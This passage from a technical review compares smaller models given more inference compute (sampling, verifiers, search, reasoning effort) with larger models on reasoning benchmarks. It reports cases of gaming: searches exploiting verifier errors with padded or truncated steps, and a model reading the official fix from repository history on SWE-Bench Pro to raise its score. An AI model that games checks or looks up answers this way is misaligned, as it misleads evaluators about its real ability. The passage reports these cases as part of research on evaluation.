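With a fixed training budget, there is a further reason to shrink the model, because a smaller model can train on more tokens. At the size that is best for a single answer, the benefit of the extra tokens exactly cancels the harm from having slightly fewer parameters. A small cut in size therefore barely raises the loss, and it allows more samples. Under the original Chinchilla fit for ordinary text prediction, whose constants Sardana and colleagues list, a 1-billion-parameter model is best trained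 on about 44 billion tokens. Halving its size alone would add 0.094 to the loss. Halving its size and doubling its training tokens adds only 0.018 for the same training compute, and the halved model can draw twice as many samples.

A weakness of the additive formula is that it gives k a separate term, so an increase in model size lowers L by the same amount whether the model gets one attempt or 10,000. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate curve for each k to Pythia models on GSM8K. The exponent on training compute rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000, and the curve's floor disappeared by about 100 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues also needed a term in which training compute and k interact. The formula for the exchange exponent is therefore an approximation, and probably a worse one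 when k changes by several orders of magnitude.

Roberts and colleagues' second model lets the two interact. It predicts pass@k directly, in three steps:

1. The ordinary loss formula, without a sampling term, predicts the loss from N and D.
2. One function of that loss gives the average chance of success at a single attempt, and another gives how widely the chances are spread across questions. Together they define a Beta distribution with parameters a and b.
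3. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution gives pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b), where B is a standard mathematical function, the Beta function.

Putting the average success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates the share of problems solved. In the example above, where half the problems are unsolvable, this gives 87% after 100 samples, but the true figure is 49%.

### Small models trained for longer

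To fit both models, Roberts and colleagues used 106 checkpoints with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They took 85 from an earlier study and trained 21 themselves on far more tokens per parameter than usual. The eight tasks had to be simple enough for such small models. Four were existing benchmarks: LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and the science question sets ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. The other four were sets of 1,000 short completions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on simple facts, arithmetic, everyday causes and spatial relations. For every question, they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer and calculated pass@k from it, which treats the attempts as independent.

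Both models lead to much smaller and more heavily overtrained networks than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter does, and the Beta model's networks are the smallest and most overtrained. Roberts and colleagues extended the forecasts to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest budget in their data, so the recommended sizes at that scale are very uncertain.

The direct tests are more convincing. The researchers first fitted both models to the 85 older checkpoints, then predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The additive law's predictions were off by 2.8% and the Beta model's by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Next, they compared real checkpoints trained with the same compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and gave each an inference budget of 2 billion FLOPs per token. That budget allows about 27 samples from a 37-million-parameter model but only about one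 from a 901-million-parameter model.

Overtrained models won on all eight tasks. The last column of the table gives the limit each win implies for the exchange rate. Because pass@k grows at most in proportion to k, a model that scores four times as high as its rival needs at most a quarter as many samples to match the rival's score.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model | Reduction in size | Extra samples needed to tie, at most |
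|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) | 12× | 6.7× |
| OpenBookQA | 1.40% (37M) | 0.30% (901M) | 24× | 5.2× |
| SciQ | 1.20% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) | 17× | 3.0× |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) | 4.1× | 2.1× |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) | 11× | 4.3× |
| Arithmetic | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) | 24× | 7.7× |
| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37M) | 1.4% (901M) | 24× | 4.2× |
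| Spatial relations | 6.0% (37M) | 1.1% (901M) | 24× | 4.5× |

On OpenBookQA, for example, a model 24 times smaller needs at most about five times as many samples, so it uses about a fifth of the inference FLOPs. Across the eight tasks, the exchange exponent between parameters and samples is 1.3 to 2.5 or more. These exponents compare models trained with equal compute, so they don't test the formula above, which holds training tokens fixed. By the 6ND rule, the 37-million-parameter model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and much of its strength must come from that data.

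The comparison may also unfairly favor the small models. On five tasks, they are compared with the 901-million-parameter model, which saw only about 5 tokens per parameter at this training budget. A model about half that size would have been closer to the 20-token rule and could have drawn two samples instead of one. Scores on several tasks are also too low for either model to be useful in practice. The lowest are on ARC-Easy, at 0.14% against 0.07%.

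Companies don't usually release a model straight after pretraining, so Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned every checkpoint on the training sets of ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. They did this in two ways, training either on questions and answers together or on the answers only. The best overtrained model scored higher in all six comparisons. On OpenBookQA with answers only, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 2.6%, compared with 0.38% for a model with 901 million. The smallest gap in relative terms was on SciQ, where an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8% and a model with 347 million scored 57.6%.

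Fine-tuning moved the best balance part of the way back towards larger models. This agrees with earlier research that found overtrained models harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models and which could shift the balance again.

### Many users and many attempts

Sardana and colleagues had already recommended training smaller models for longer, but for a different reason. They minimise the total compute for training and serving a model of a given quality, 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. The saving was 17% in the earlier example and is 28% for a developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens.

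In this calculation each question gets one answer. More use increases the compute a large model needs but doesn't make any model more accurate, so 100 attempts at one question count the same as single answers to 100 questions. Roberts and colleagues include the gain from repeated attempts but leave out the number of questions. They set separate budgets for training and for each token served, so their recommendation is the same for a thousand users as for a billion. A developer could combine the two approaches by minimising 6ND + 2NkT for a target pass@k, where T is now the number of tokens in a single attempt at every question. Heavy use and repeated attempts would then both favour a smaller model.

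Both recommendations depend on small models continuing to improve through very long training. Sardana and colleagues tested this on 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones showed no sign of levelling off by 1,000, the highest ratio tested for them. But the gains came more slowly than scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs predict. Roberts and colleagues' forecasts were also too optimistic for their overtrained checkpoints. Small overtrained models seem to be the better choice for repeated sampling, though probably by less than the fitted laws suggest.

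### Recognising the correct answer

Every rate in this section counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is correct, which assumes that someone can recognise the correct one. This is realistic for Lean proofs, since the proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. But GSM8K and MATH have no such checker, so two of the smaller Llama model's three wins relied on the answer key. So did the LAMBADA score of 49.9%, which is the share of passages where the right last word was among about 27 guesses. A user who could pick out that word could probably have supplied it without the model.

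Pass@k can be much higher than the accuracy of a single chosen answer. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's pass@k from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues had to choose one answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

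## Verifiers and guided search

Without an answer key, a system needs a method for choosing one answer from the samples, and choosing poorly loses most of the benefit of sampling. The exchange rate therefore depends on this method as well as on the two models.

### Voting and ranking

The cheapest method is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer and needs no second model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved where the vote ends up as samples accumulate. It settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. The probability that n samples elect some other answer is at most

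A·exp(−nδ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers and δ is the gap in probability between the two likeliest. When the gap halves, the vote needs about four times as many samples to settle.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 20% of the time, the same wrong answer 30% of the time, and many different wrong answers the rest of the time. Given enough samples, pass@k will count this question as solved, but a majority vote will almost always get it wrong, which is worse than a single attempt.

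A verifier can reverse that result. In a weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to its verifier score. If 20% of samples are correct and score 0.8 on average, while 30% make the popular mistake and score 0.4, the weighted totals are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the correct answer wins. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring of the N solutions, regardless of how many samples share its answer.

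### A verifier against a 30-fold increase in size

The best-known early rate comes from OpenAI. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, worked with GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters and the GSM8K word problems, which they released with the paper. They built a verifier in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, for two passes over the 7,500 training problems.
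2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained a second model of the same size to predict that label.

The generator's training stopped after two passes through the training data because its attempts were becoming too alike. Further training raised the accuracy of a single answer but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

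At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions per problem and the verifier picked one. The 6-billion-parameter pair scored slightly higher than the 175-billion-parameter model giving a single answer. This result is the basis for the claim that adding a verifier improves performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

The claim is right about size, but the small pair used more compute per question. Writing 100 solutions takes 100 times as much compute as writing one, and a verifier of the same size uses about as much again to read them. By the 2N rule, the pair needed about 7 times the FLOPs of the large model (200 × 6/175). The exchange exponent is about 0.6 between parameters and tokens, counting the tokens the verifier reads, and about 1.7 between parameters and FLOPs. The pair did slightly better than the large model, so it might have matched it with fewer samples.

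The comparison uses a verifier only with the small model, although the large model also improved when it had one. Most later comparisons have the same imbalance.

Accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this because it picks the solution with the highest score. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote reduced the problem. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

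"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The paper suggests that the verifier may often have relied on coarse signs of quality rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Scoring each step

A verifier that scores only finished solutions can't stop the generator from completing one that went wrong in its second line. A process reward model scores every step. The generator can produce the training labels for this model. It finishes a partial solution many times, and the share of endings with the right answer becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution. The score then estimates the chance of success from that point, much like the value output of a game-playing network.

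Beam search uses these scores to select which partial solutions to continue. With 16 beams and a width of 4, the program generates 16 first steps, keeps the best 4, generates 4 possible next steps for each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. This produces roughly as much text as 16 independent attempts. Lookahead search generates k further steps before scoring each one, which makes the score more reliable but multiplies the compute by k + 1.

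Wu and colleagues designed a softer version called REBASE, which divides the budget among the partial solutions in proportion to exp(score/0.1) instead of keeping a fixed number of them. With 16 continuations to distribute among partial solutions that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, REBASE gives them 12, 4 and 0.

On 500 MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Llemma reached 46.8% with 32 REBASE solutions, but only 45.5% with 256 ordinary samples, which took nearly seven times as much compute. The gain came almost entirely from the harder problems. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than ordinary sampling at every budget, because much of its compute went into paths that never became finished solutions. *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) reports that sampling used compute more efficiently than the existing search methods it tested, though the gains from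 simply ranking the samples levelled off. Guided search evidently isn't better in general, and its performance depends heavily on the details of the search.

Wu and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llemma and found that the 7-billion-parameter model needed about half the FLOPs of the 34-billion-parameter model for similar accuracy. Since each of the smaller model's tokens takes about a fifth as many FLOPs, it was drawing roughly 2.4 times as many samples. The table shows their results at similar compute budgets, though the larger model used about 20% more FLOPs to generate its solutions.

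| Test and method | 7B model, 32 solutions | 34B model, 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, majority vote | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| MATH, weighted vote | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| MATH, REBASE and weighted vote | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| GSM8K, majority vote | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K, weighted vote | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| GSM8K, REBASE and weighted vote | 87.3% | 86.9% |

The verifier in all these experiments was a 34-billion-parameter model. The FLOP counts seem to leave out its compute, since they are the same for best-of-N as for majority voting, which needs no verifier. Writing one MATH solution takes the small model 3.9 trillion FLOPs and the large one 19 trillion. If the verifier uses another 19 trillion to read each solution, the totals are about 23 and 38 trillion, so a solution from the large model takes only 1.7 times as much compute as one from the small model. With 2.4 times as many samples, the small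 model would then use about 1.5 times as much compute as the large one, compared with about half as much when the verifier is left out.

The rows for majority voting avoid this problem. In those rows, the small model led by about five questions out of 500 on MATH, and the large model led clearly on GSM8K. Adding a verifier let the small model catch up on GSM8K, but the verifier was a 34-billion-parameter network that processed everything the small model generated.

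In a separate experiment with Pythia models on GSM8K, the best model size also changed with the inference budget. Small models were best at low budgets, but large models overtook them at higher budgets, once the small models' accuracy had levelled off. The fitted relation between the budget C and the best size N was log₁₀C = 1.19 log₁₀N + 2.03. With ten times the budget, the best model is therefore about seven times larger and generates only 1.4 times as many tokens.

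### Search and revision with PaLM 2

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) conducted the most careful early study of the trade-off, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* on MATH, with 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each test problem 2,048 times and divided the problems into five equal groups by the model's success rate.

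Snell et al. first trained a process reward model on an existing set of human-labelled steps, but even best-of-N selection exploited its errors. GPT-4 had written the labelled steps, and they suspected that the labels were less suited to judging PaLM 2's solutions. They therefore derived new labels from PaLM 2's own completions.

Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank at larger budgets, up to 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. The stronger searches had started to exploit the verifier, for example by adding repetitive, uninformative steps or by cutting solutions down to one or two steps. On the two easiest groups of problems, beam search got worse as the budget grew. It consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest group.

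Their other method was revision, in which the model reads its earlier attempts and writes a new one. Prompting a model to correct itself had mostly failed in earlier work, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They preferred wrong answers worded similarly to the right one, so that the model would learn to edit instead of starting afresh. Accuracy kept improving beyond four revisions. But the training sequences never contained a correct earlier attempt, and the model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a verifier to choose the final answer from the whole sequence.

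Revision narrowly beat independent sampling for the same number of answers. It worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt is often nearly right. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, presumably because revising a fundamentally wrong approach doesn't help. Choosing the best strategy for each level of difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 solutions instead of 256.

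### Matching the budget of a 14-fold larger model

Snell and colleagues then compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times its size that answered once. They held total compute equal, training included, using the formula from the first section. It follows from the usual approximations. Let X = 6N·D_pretrain be the small model's pretraining compute and Y = 2N·D_inference its normal inference compute. A model with M times the parameters, the same training data and the same number of output tokens uses M(X + Y). If the small model may spend that total, its inference can grow by a factor k such that

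X + kY = M(X + Y), so k = M + (M − 1)X/Y.

Since X/Y = 3D_pretrain/D_inference, this is the same formula.

With M = 14, and with R for the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens, k is 14 + 39/R.

A win by the small model with k times as many tokens also limits the exchange rate. The small model needed at most k times as many tokens to tie, so the exponent between parameters and tokens is at least ln 14/ln k.

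| R | Extra inference allowed | Exponent if the small model wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× | at least 0.48 |
| 0.79 | 63× | at least 0.64 |
| 22 | 16× | at least 0.96 |

On easy questions, the small model tended to do better even under heavy use, so its exponent there was close to 1 or higher. On medium-difficulty questions, it generally did better when R was below 1. The large model was usually better on the two hardest groups of questions, or when R was high. On the very hardest questions, extra inference compute helped so little that there may be no exchange rate to measure. Snell and colleagues conclude that pretraining and test-time compute are not exchangeable one for one.

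In the GPT-3 comparison, M is 29 and inference compute increases 200-fold. By the same formula, the two totals are equal when R is about 0.5, assuming that both models had the same amount of training data. The small pair uses less compute overall when R is lower, and the large model uses less when R is higher.

Several choices in the PaLM 2 comparison favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty using the true answers, which a user wouldn't have. Groups based on the verifier's scores worked nearly as well for choosing a search strategy, though some of the benefit disappeared at high budgets. Both methods used 2,048 samples per question, about eight times the largest budget in the table, and Snell and colleagues left this compute out for simplicity. They suggest reusing the samples to answer the question, or training a model to predict difficulty directly.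 Their search budget also counts only the solutions the model generates, not the compute used to run the verifier on them.

The large model was also at a disadvantage because it had no verifier and all of its extra training compute went into parameters. Under the square-root rule, 14 times the training compute would be better used on about 3.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data, which would also reduce the compute needed for each answer. Snell and colleagues left a comparison with such a model to future work.

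### Newer models and the cost of the verifier

By 2025 the headline ratios had grown much larger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with several verifiers and search methods, choosing the combination for each model and difficulty level. AIME24 in the table is a set of 30 competition problems, harder than those in MATH-500. The larger models answered each problem once.

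| Small model with search | MATH-500 | AIME24 | Larger model | MATH-500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B, budget of 512 | 72.2% | 10.0% | Llama, 405B | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Llama, 3B | 75.6% | 30.0% | Llama, 405B | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 95.2% | 83.3% | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The answer to the title's question is therefore yes on MATH-500 and no on AIME24. Raising the 1-billion-parameter model's budget to 512 lowered its AIME24 score from 16.7% to 10.0%, though the difference is only two problems. The 3-billion-parameter model won on both tests, but its lead on AIME24 was also only two problems. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that a 7-billion-parameter model beats DeepSeek-R1 on both tests, but in their results it scored 2.1 points lower on MATH-500.

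They count 3.07 × 10¹⁷ inference FLOPs for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion-parameter one. By the 2N rule, the small model generated nearly 100 times as many tokens to make up for a 135-fold difference in size, an exponent slightly above 1. But their FLOPs table omits the verifiers, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. If the verifier read every token once, even the smallest would bring the total to 4.6 × 10¹⁷, slightly more than the large model used. A 7-billion-parameter verifier would bring it to about 2.4 times the large model's compute, and a 72-billion-parameter one to about 18 times. The comparison therefore probably favored the small Llama on inference compute, although that model also took about 225 times less compute to pretrain.

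The pretraining figure in the DeepSeek comparison, 5.96 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, fits the 6ND rule only if all 671 billion of DeepSeek-R1's parameters are counted, but the model uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. If the inference figure also counts all 671 billion, the small model used about 3.7 times more inference compute than DeepSeek-R1 rather than five times less, even before adding a verifier. The small model was also trained on 800,000 reasoning samples that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so part of its ability came from the model it was compared with.

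Results within the Qwen2.5 family avoid some of these difficulties. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 85.6% with guided search, compared with 83.8% for a single answer from the 72-billion-parameter model. Guided search raised the larger model's score to 91.8%. With search, every Qwen model with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 90.6% and 91.8%, so a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference.

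The verifier probably accounts for part of that. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues use the second figure in the comparison. Scoring 256 solutions with the larger verifier takes about 256 times as much arithmetic as writing one answer of the same length with a 72-billion-parameter model. The small generator needs less memory, but the system still has to run the large network.

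Verifiers also transfer badly between models. When Liu and colleagues guided an 8-billion-parameter Llama with some of the older verifiers, which had been trained on other models' solutions, step-by-step search did worse than a majority vote. Under the same nominal budget, search generated nearly twice as many tokens with one verifier as with another that was otherwise similar, perhaps because one of them had been trained on longer solutions. An exchange rate measured with one verifier may therefore be wrong for another, even if the generator and the test stay the same.

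A verifier that takes little compute would make it more attractive to trade parameters for inference-time compute. *PROMISE* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for video recommendations at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. The recommendation model picks an item by generating a short code that runs from a broad category to a specific item, so an early mistake sends the rest of the search to the wrong part of the catalogue. A small verifier scores each partial code and discards bad ones. It reuses the main model's processing of the user's history, so it adds little computation. Guo and colleagues report that smaller models with a wider search match or outperform larger ones, which suggests that inference-time compute can substitute for parameters outside mathematics too.

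### The ceiling from false positives

Even a free verifier limits the exchange if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, consider a program that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. If each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is

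p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, it gives 0.3/0.37, or 81%.

| Attempts allowed | Verifier accepts an answer | Accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% of questions | 30% of questions |
| 2 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |
| unlimited | 100% | 81% |

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but 19% of accepted answers are still wrong, so the small model cannot match a larger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. To match it, the small model would need a verifier with a false-positive rate below 7.6%. With the same verifier, a weaker model has a lower maximum accuracy. At p = 0.1, only 53% of accepted answers are correct.

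Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and much more extensive tests to check whether a program was correct. Weaker models had more false positives among their accepted programs. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples, because their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try. Typical false positives failed on an empty list, mishandled decimal numbers or ran too slowly on large inputs.

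The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so the size of the gap is specific to these benchmarks. Human programmers wrote the tests. A developer using tests written by a language model might face a lower ceiling, since such tests can also reject correct programs. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have higher success rates and therefore higher ceilings, but the formula applies to them too.

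Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when accepting a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, and sometimes zero, even with free computation. The number is low because later attempts go mostly to hard questions, where correct answers are rare. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.1, only about 9% of accepted answers are correct.

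A stronger verifier raises the ceiling: cutting the false-positive rate in the example from 10% to 1% lifts it from 81% to 98%. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so f is effectively zero and the ceiling disappears. The model with p = 0.3 then exceeds 85% accuracy after six attempts. A checker that failed to recognise half of the correct proofs would only double the number of attempts to 12.

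Of the smaller Llama model's three wins in the previous section, the one on MiniF2F is therefore the clearest evidence that inference-time compute can substitute for parameters in practice.

A proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem into that statement, a valid proof may answer the wrong question. Most tasks have no formal statement. In a survey of 20 papers on verification, Stroebl and colleagues found eight that used a verifier without false positives. All eight were about mathematics and used proof checkers.

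## Longer reasoning in smaller models

Where no proof checker exists, a model can do some of the checking itself. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, trying an approach, looking for mistakes and starting again if it finds one. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in late 2024. *Exstill* (2026) reports that every frontier model now reasons. The extra computation goes into a single attempt, so nobody has to choose between samples. The exchange rate depends on how many more tokens a smaller model needs and on what those tokens actually cost.

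### How training and effort settings control length

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The system needs this verifier only during training. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure makes reasoning chains longer because the reward depends only on the final answer, with no penalty for using more tokens. Training therefore favors a longer chain whenever it raises the chance of success, even slightly.

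More reinforcement learning can also raise scores without changing a model's size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Extended reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by more than 4 points on AIME and by 20 points on an instruction-following test. Two models of different sizes are therefore comparable only if they have had similar reinforcement learning, which developers rarely describe in enough detail to check.

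Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how many tokens a model uses before it answers. OpenAI's runs from "none" to "max". Other developers use similar names, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists very different mechanisms behind them. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when a token budget runs out. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a budget set for each problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling with a penalty per token and a requested effort level. "High" may therefore mean very different amounts of computation in different models. Within one model, harder problems also usually take more tokens at the same setting, so an exchange rate has to be calculated from the tokens the models actually generated.

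### OpenAI's family of models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has the best-controlled comparison of model size and reasoning effort, though it is mainly about how easily a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute covered two orders of magnitude, with more compute going to deeper and wider models. Under the square-root rule, the largest would have about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. OpenAI then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran each at many levels of reasoning effort, and averaged its pass rates on GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces programming problems.

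In general, a smaller model at higher effort could replace a larger one at low effort with only a small loss of capability, but it used more inference compute. Each of its tokens takes less compute, so the number of tokens must have grown by a larger factor than the model size shrank. The exchange exponent between parameters and tokens was therefore below 1 in these comparisons. OpenAI's chart marks compute multipliers for a few example substitutions, but the write-up gives no general rate.

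This design avoids a weakness of most verifier comparisons, because the large model can use extra compute too. But the smaller model replaced a larger one running at low effort, so the result doesn't show that it could match the larger one at its best.

OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be luck. The tests also resembled the training tasks, and the trade-off might look different on unfamiliar ones. The points on the curves are interpolated between measured efforts. The curves also average three tests, so the substitution may fail on one of them even if it holds on average. OpenAI did not include waiting time in the comparison.

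### Effort levels in commercial models

Sun and colleagues tested eight recent models at several effort settings, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 (luna, terra and sol). The table compares low effort with extra high, the highest setting they tested for this family. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that a model carries out as an agent, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results over many steps.

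| Model | AIME 2026, low → extra high | GPQA-Diamond, low → extra high | Terminal-Bench, low → extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% |

Luna at extra high effort tied with sol at low effort on AIME, came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond and was 5.6 points behind on Terminal-Bench. This resembles OpenAI's result, but it doesn't give an exchange rate between parameters and compute, because OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models. Luna was by far the cheapest of the three to run, which suggests that it is the smallest, but prices also depend on efficiency and profit margins. Claude Sonnet 5's AIME score rose from 72.3% at low effort to 97.3% at extra high, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's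 size either.

Raising effort helps less reliably on agent tasks. When sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort that they had solved at their lowest. But Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra effort stopped helping sol than that it did harm.

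Higher effort can also raise a score because the model looks up the answer more often. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, the stored history of the software could contain the official fix. Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both efforts. Some other models still benefited from higher effort. Kimi K3, for example, rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at max. Anyone calculating an exchange rate from the original version would have mistaken looking up answers for better reasoning, although the sample had only 44 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

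Even the number of reasoning tokens can be a misleading measure of what an agent costs to run. On tasks that luna solved at every setting, it took an average of 21.5 steps with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. The model reads a growing record of its earlier steps at each new step, and this reading cost more than the reasoning had.

Where a reliable check exists, a user can vary the effort setting within a task. Kimi K3 scored 73.0% on Terminal-Bench with max effort throughout. Starting at low effort and retrying at max only after a failure raised the score to 84.3% and cut the cost by 30.5%. Part of the gain in score comes from having two attempts instead of one.

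### The estimate for GPQA-Diamond

Ruiloba Portilla used many published models, instead of one family, to estimate the rate for GPQA-Diamond, which is 14.4 times as many tokens for a tenth of the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla was then a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and the post doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

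The two token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, appear to be totals for a full run of the benchmark. If each run covered the 198 questions once, they come to about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. An answer of 560 tokens contains very little reasoning by current standards, so the estimate may partly be a comparison of reasoning models with models that answer almost directly.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and then into eight bands by the number of tokens they used. Ruiloba Portilla averaged the ten best scores in each group and took the token counts from the points where these averages cross 70%. Given the width of the compute bands, two models from bands a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by 3.2 to 32 times. At those extremes, the exponent relating training compute to tokens would be 0.43 or 1.29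 instead of 0.86. Averaging makes the extremes unlikely, but the exponent is not accurate to two decimal places.

Training compute is only an estimate for most closed models, and the models also differ in their developers, release dates, data, architecture and reinforcement learning. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that these differences can matter more than compute. It tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, science and coding, and was later extended to 2026 models. At almost the same accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per problem with 84.5% accuracy, while its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 with 83.0%. Du and colleagues chose problems on which token use varied widely, so the gaps are larger than on a typical benchmark. Still, training methods could easily account for a large part of a factor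 of 14.4 between two groups of models.

A test of long documents gave a similar rate, about ten times as many tokens for a tenth of the training compute. The two gpt-oss models are a better-controlled comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day. The 120-billion-parameter model used nine times the training compute of the 20-billion-parameter one and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more.

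The GPQA figure is in tokens, not FLOPs. Under the square-root rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14.4 times as many tokens takes only 4.6 times the FLOPs. With those caveats, the estimate can still be used to roughly quantify a reasoning overhead, provided that the result includes the estimate's uncertainty.

### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

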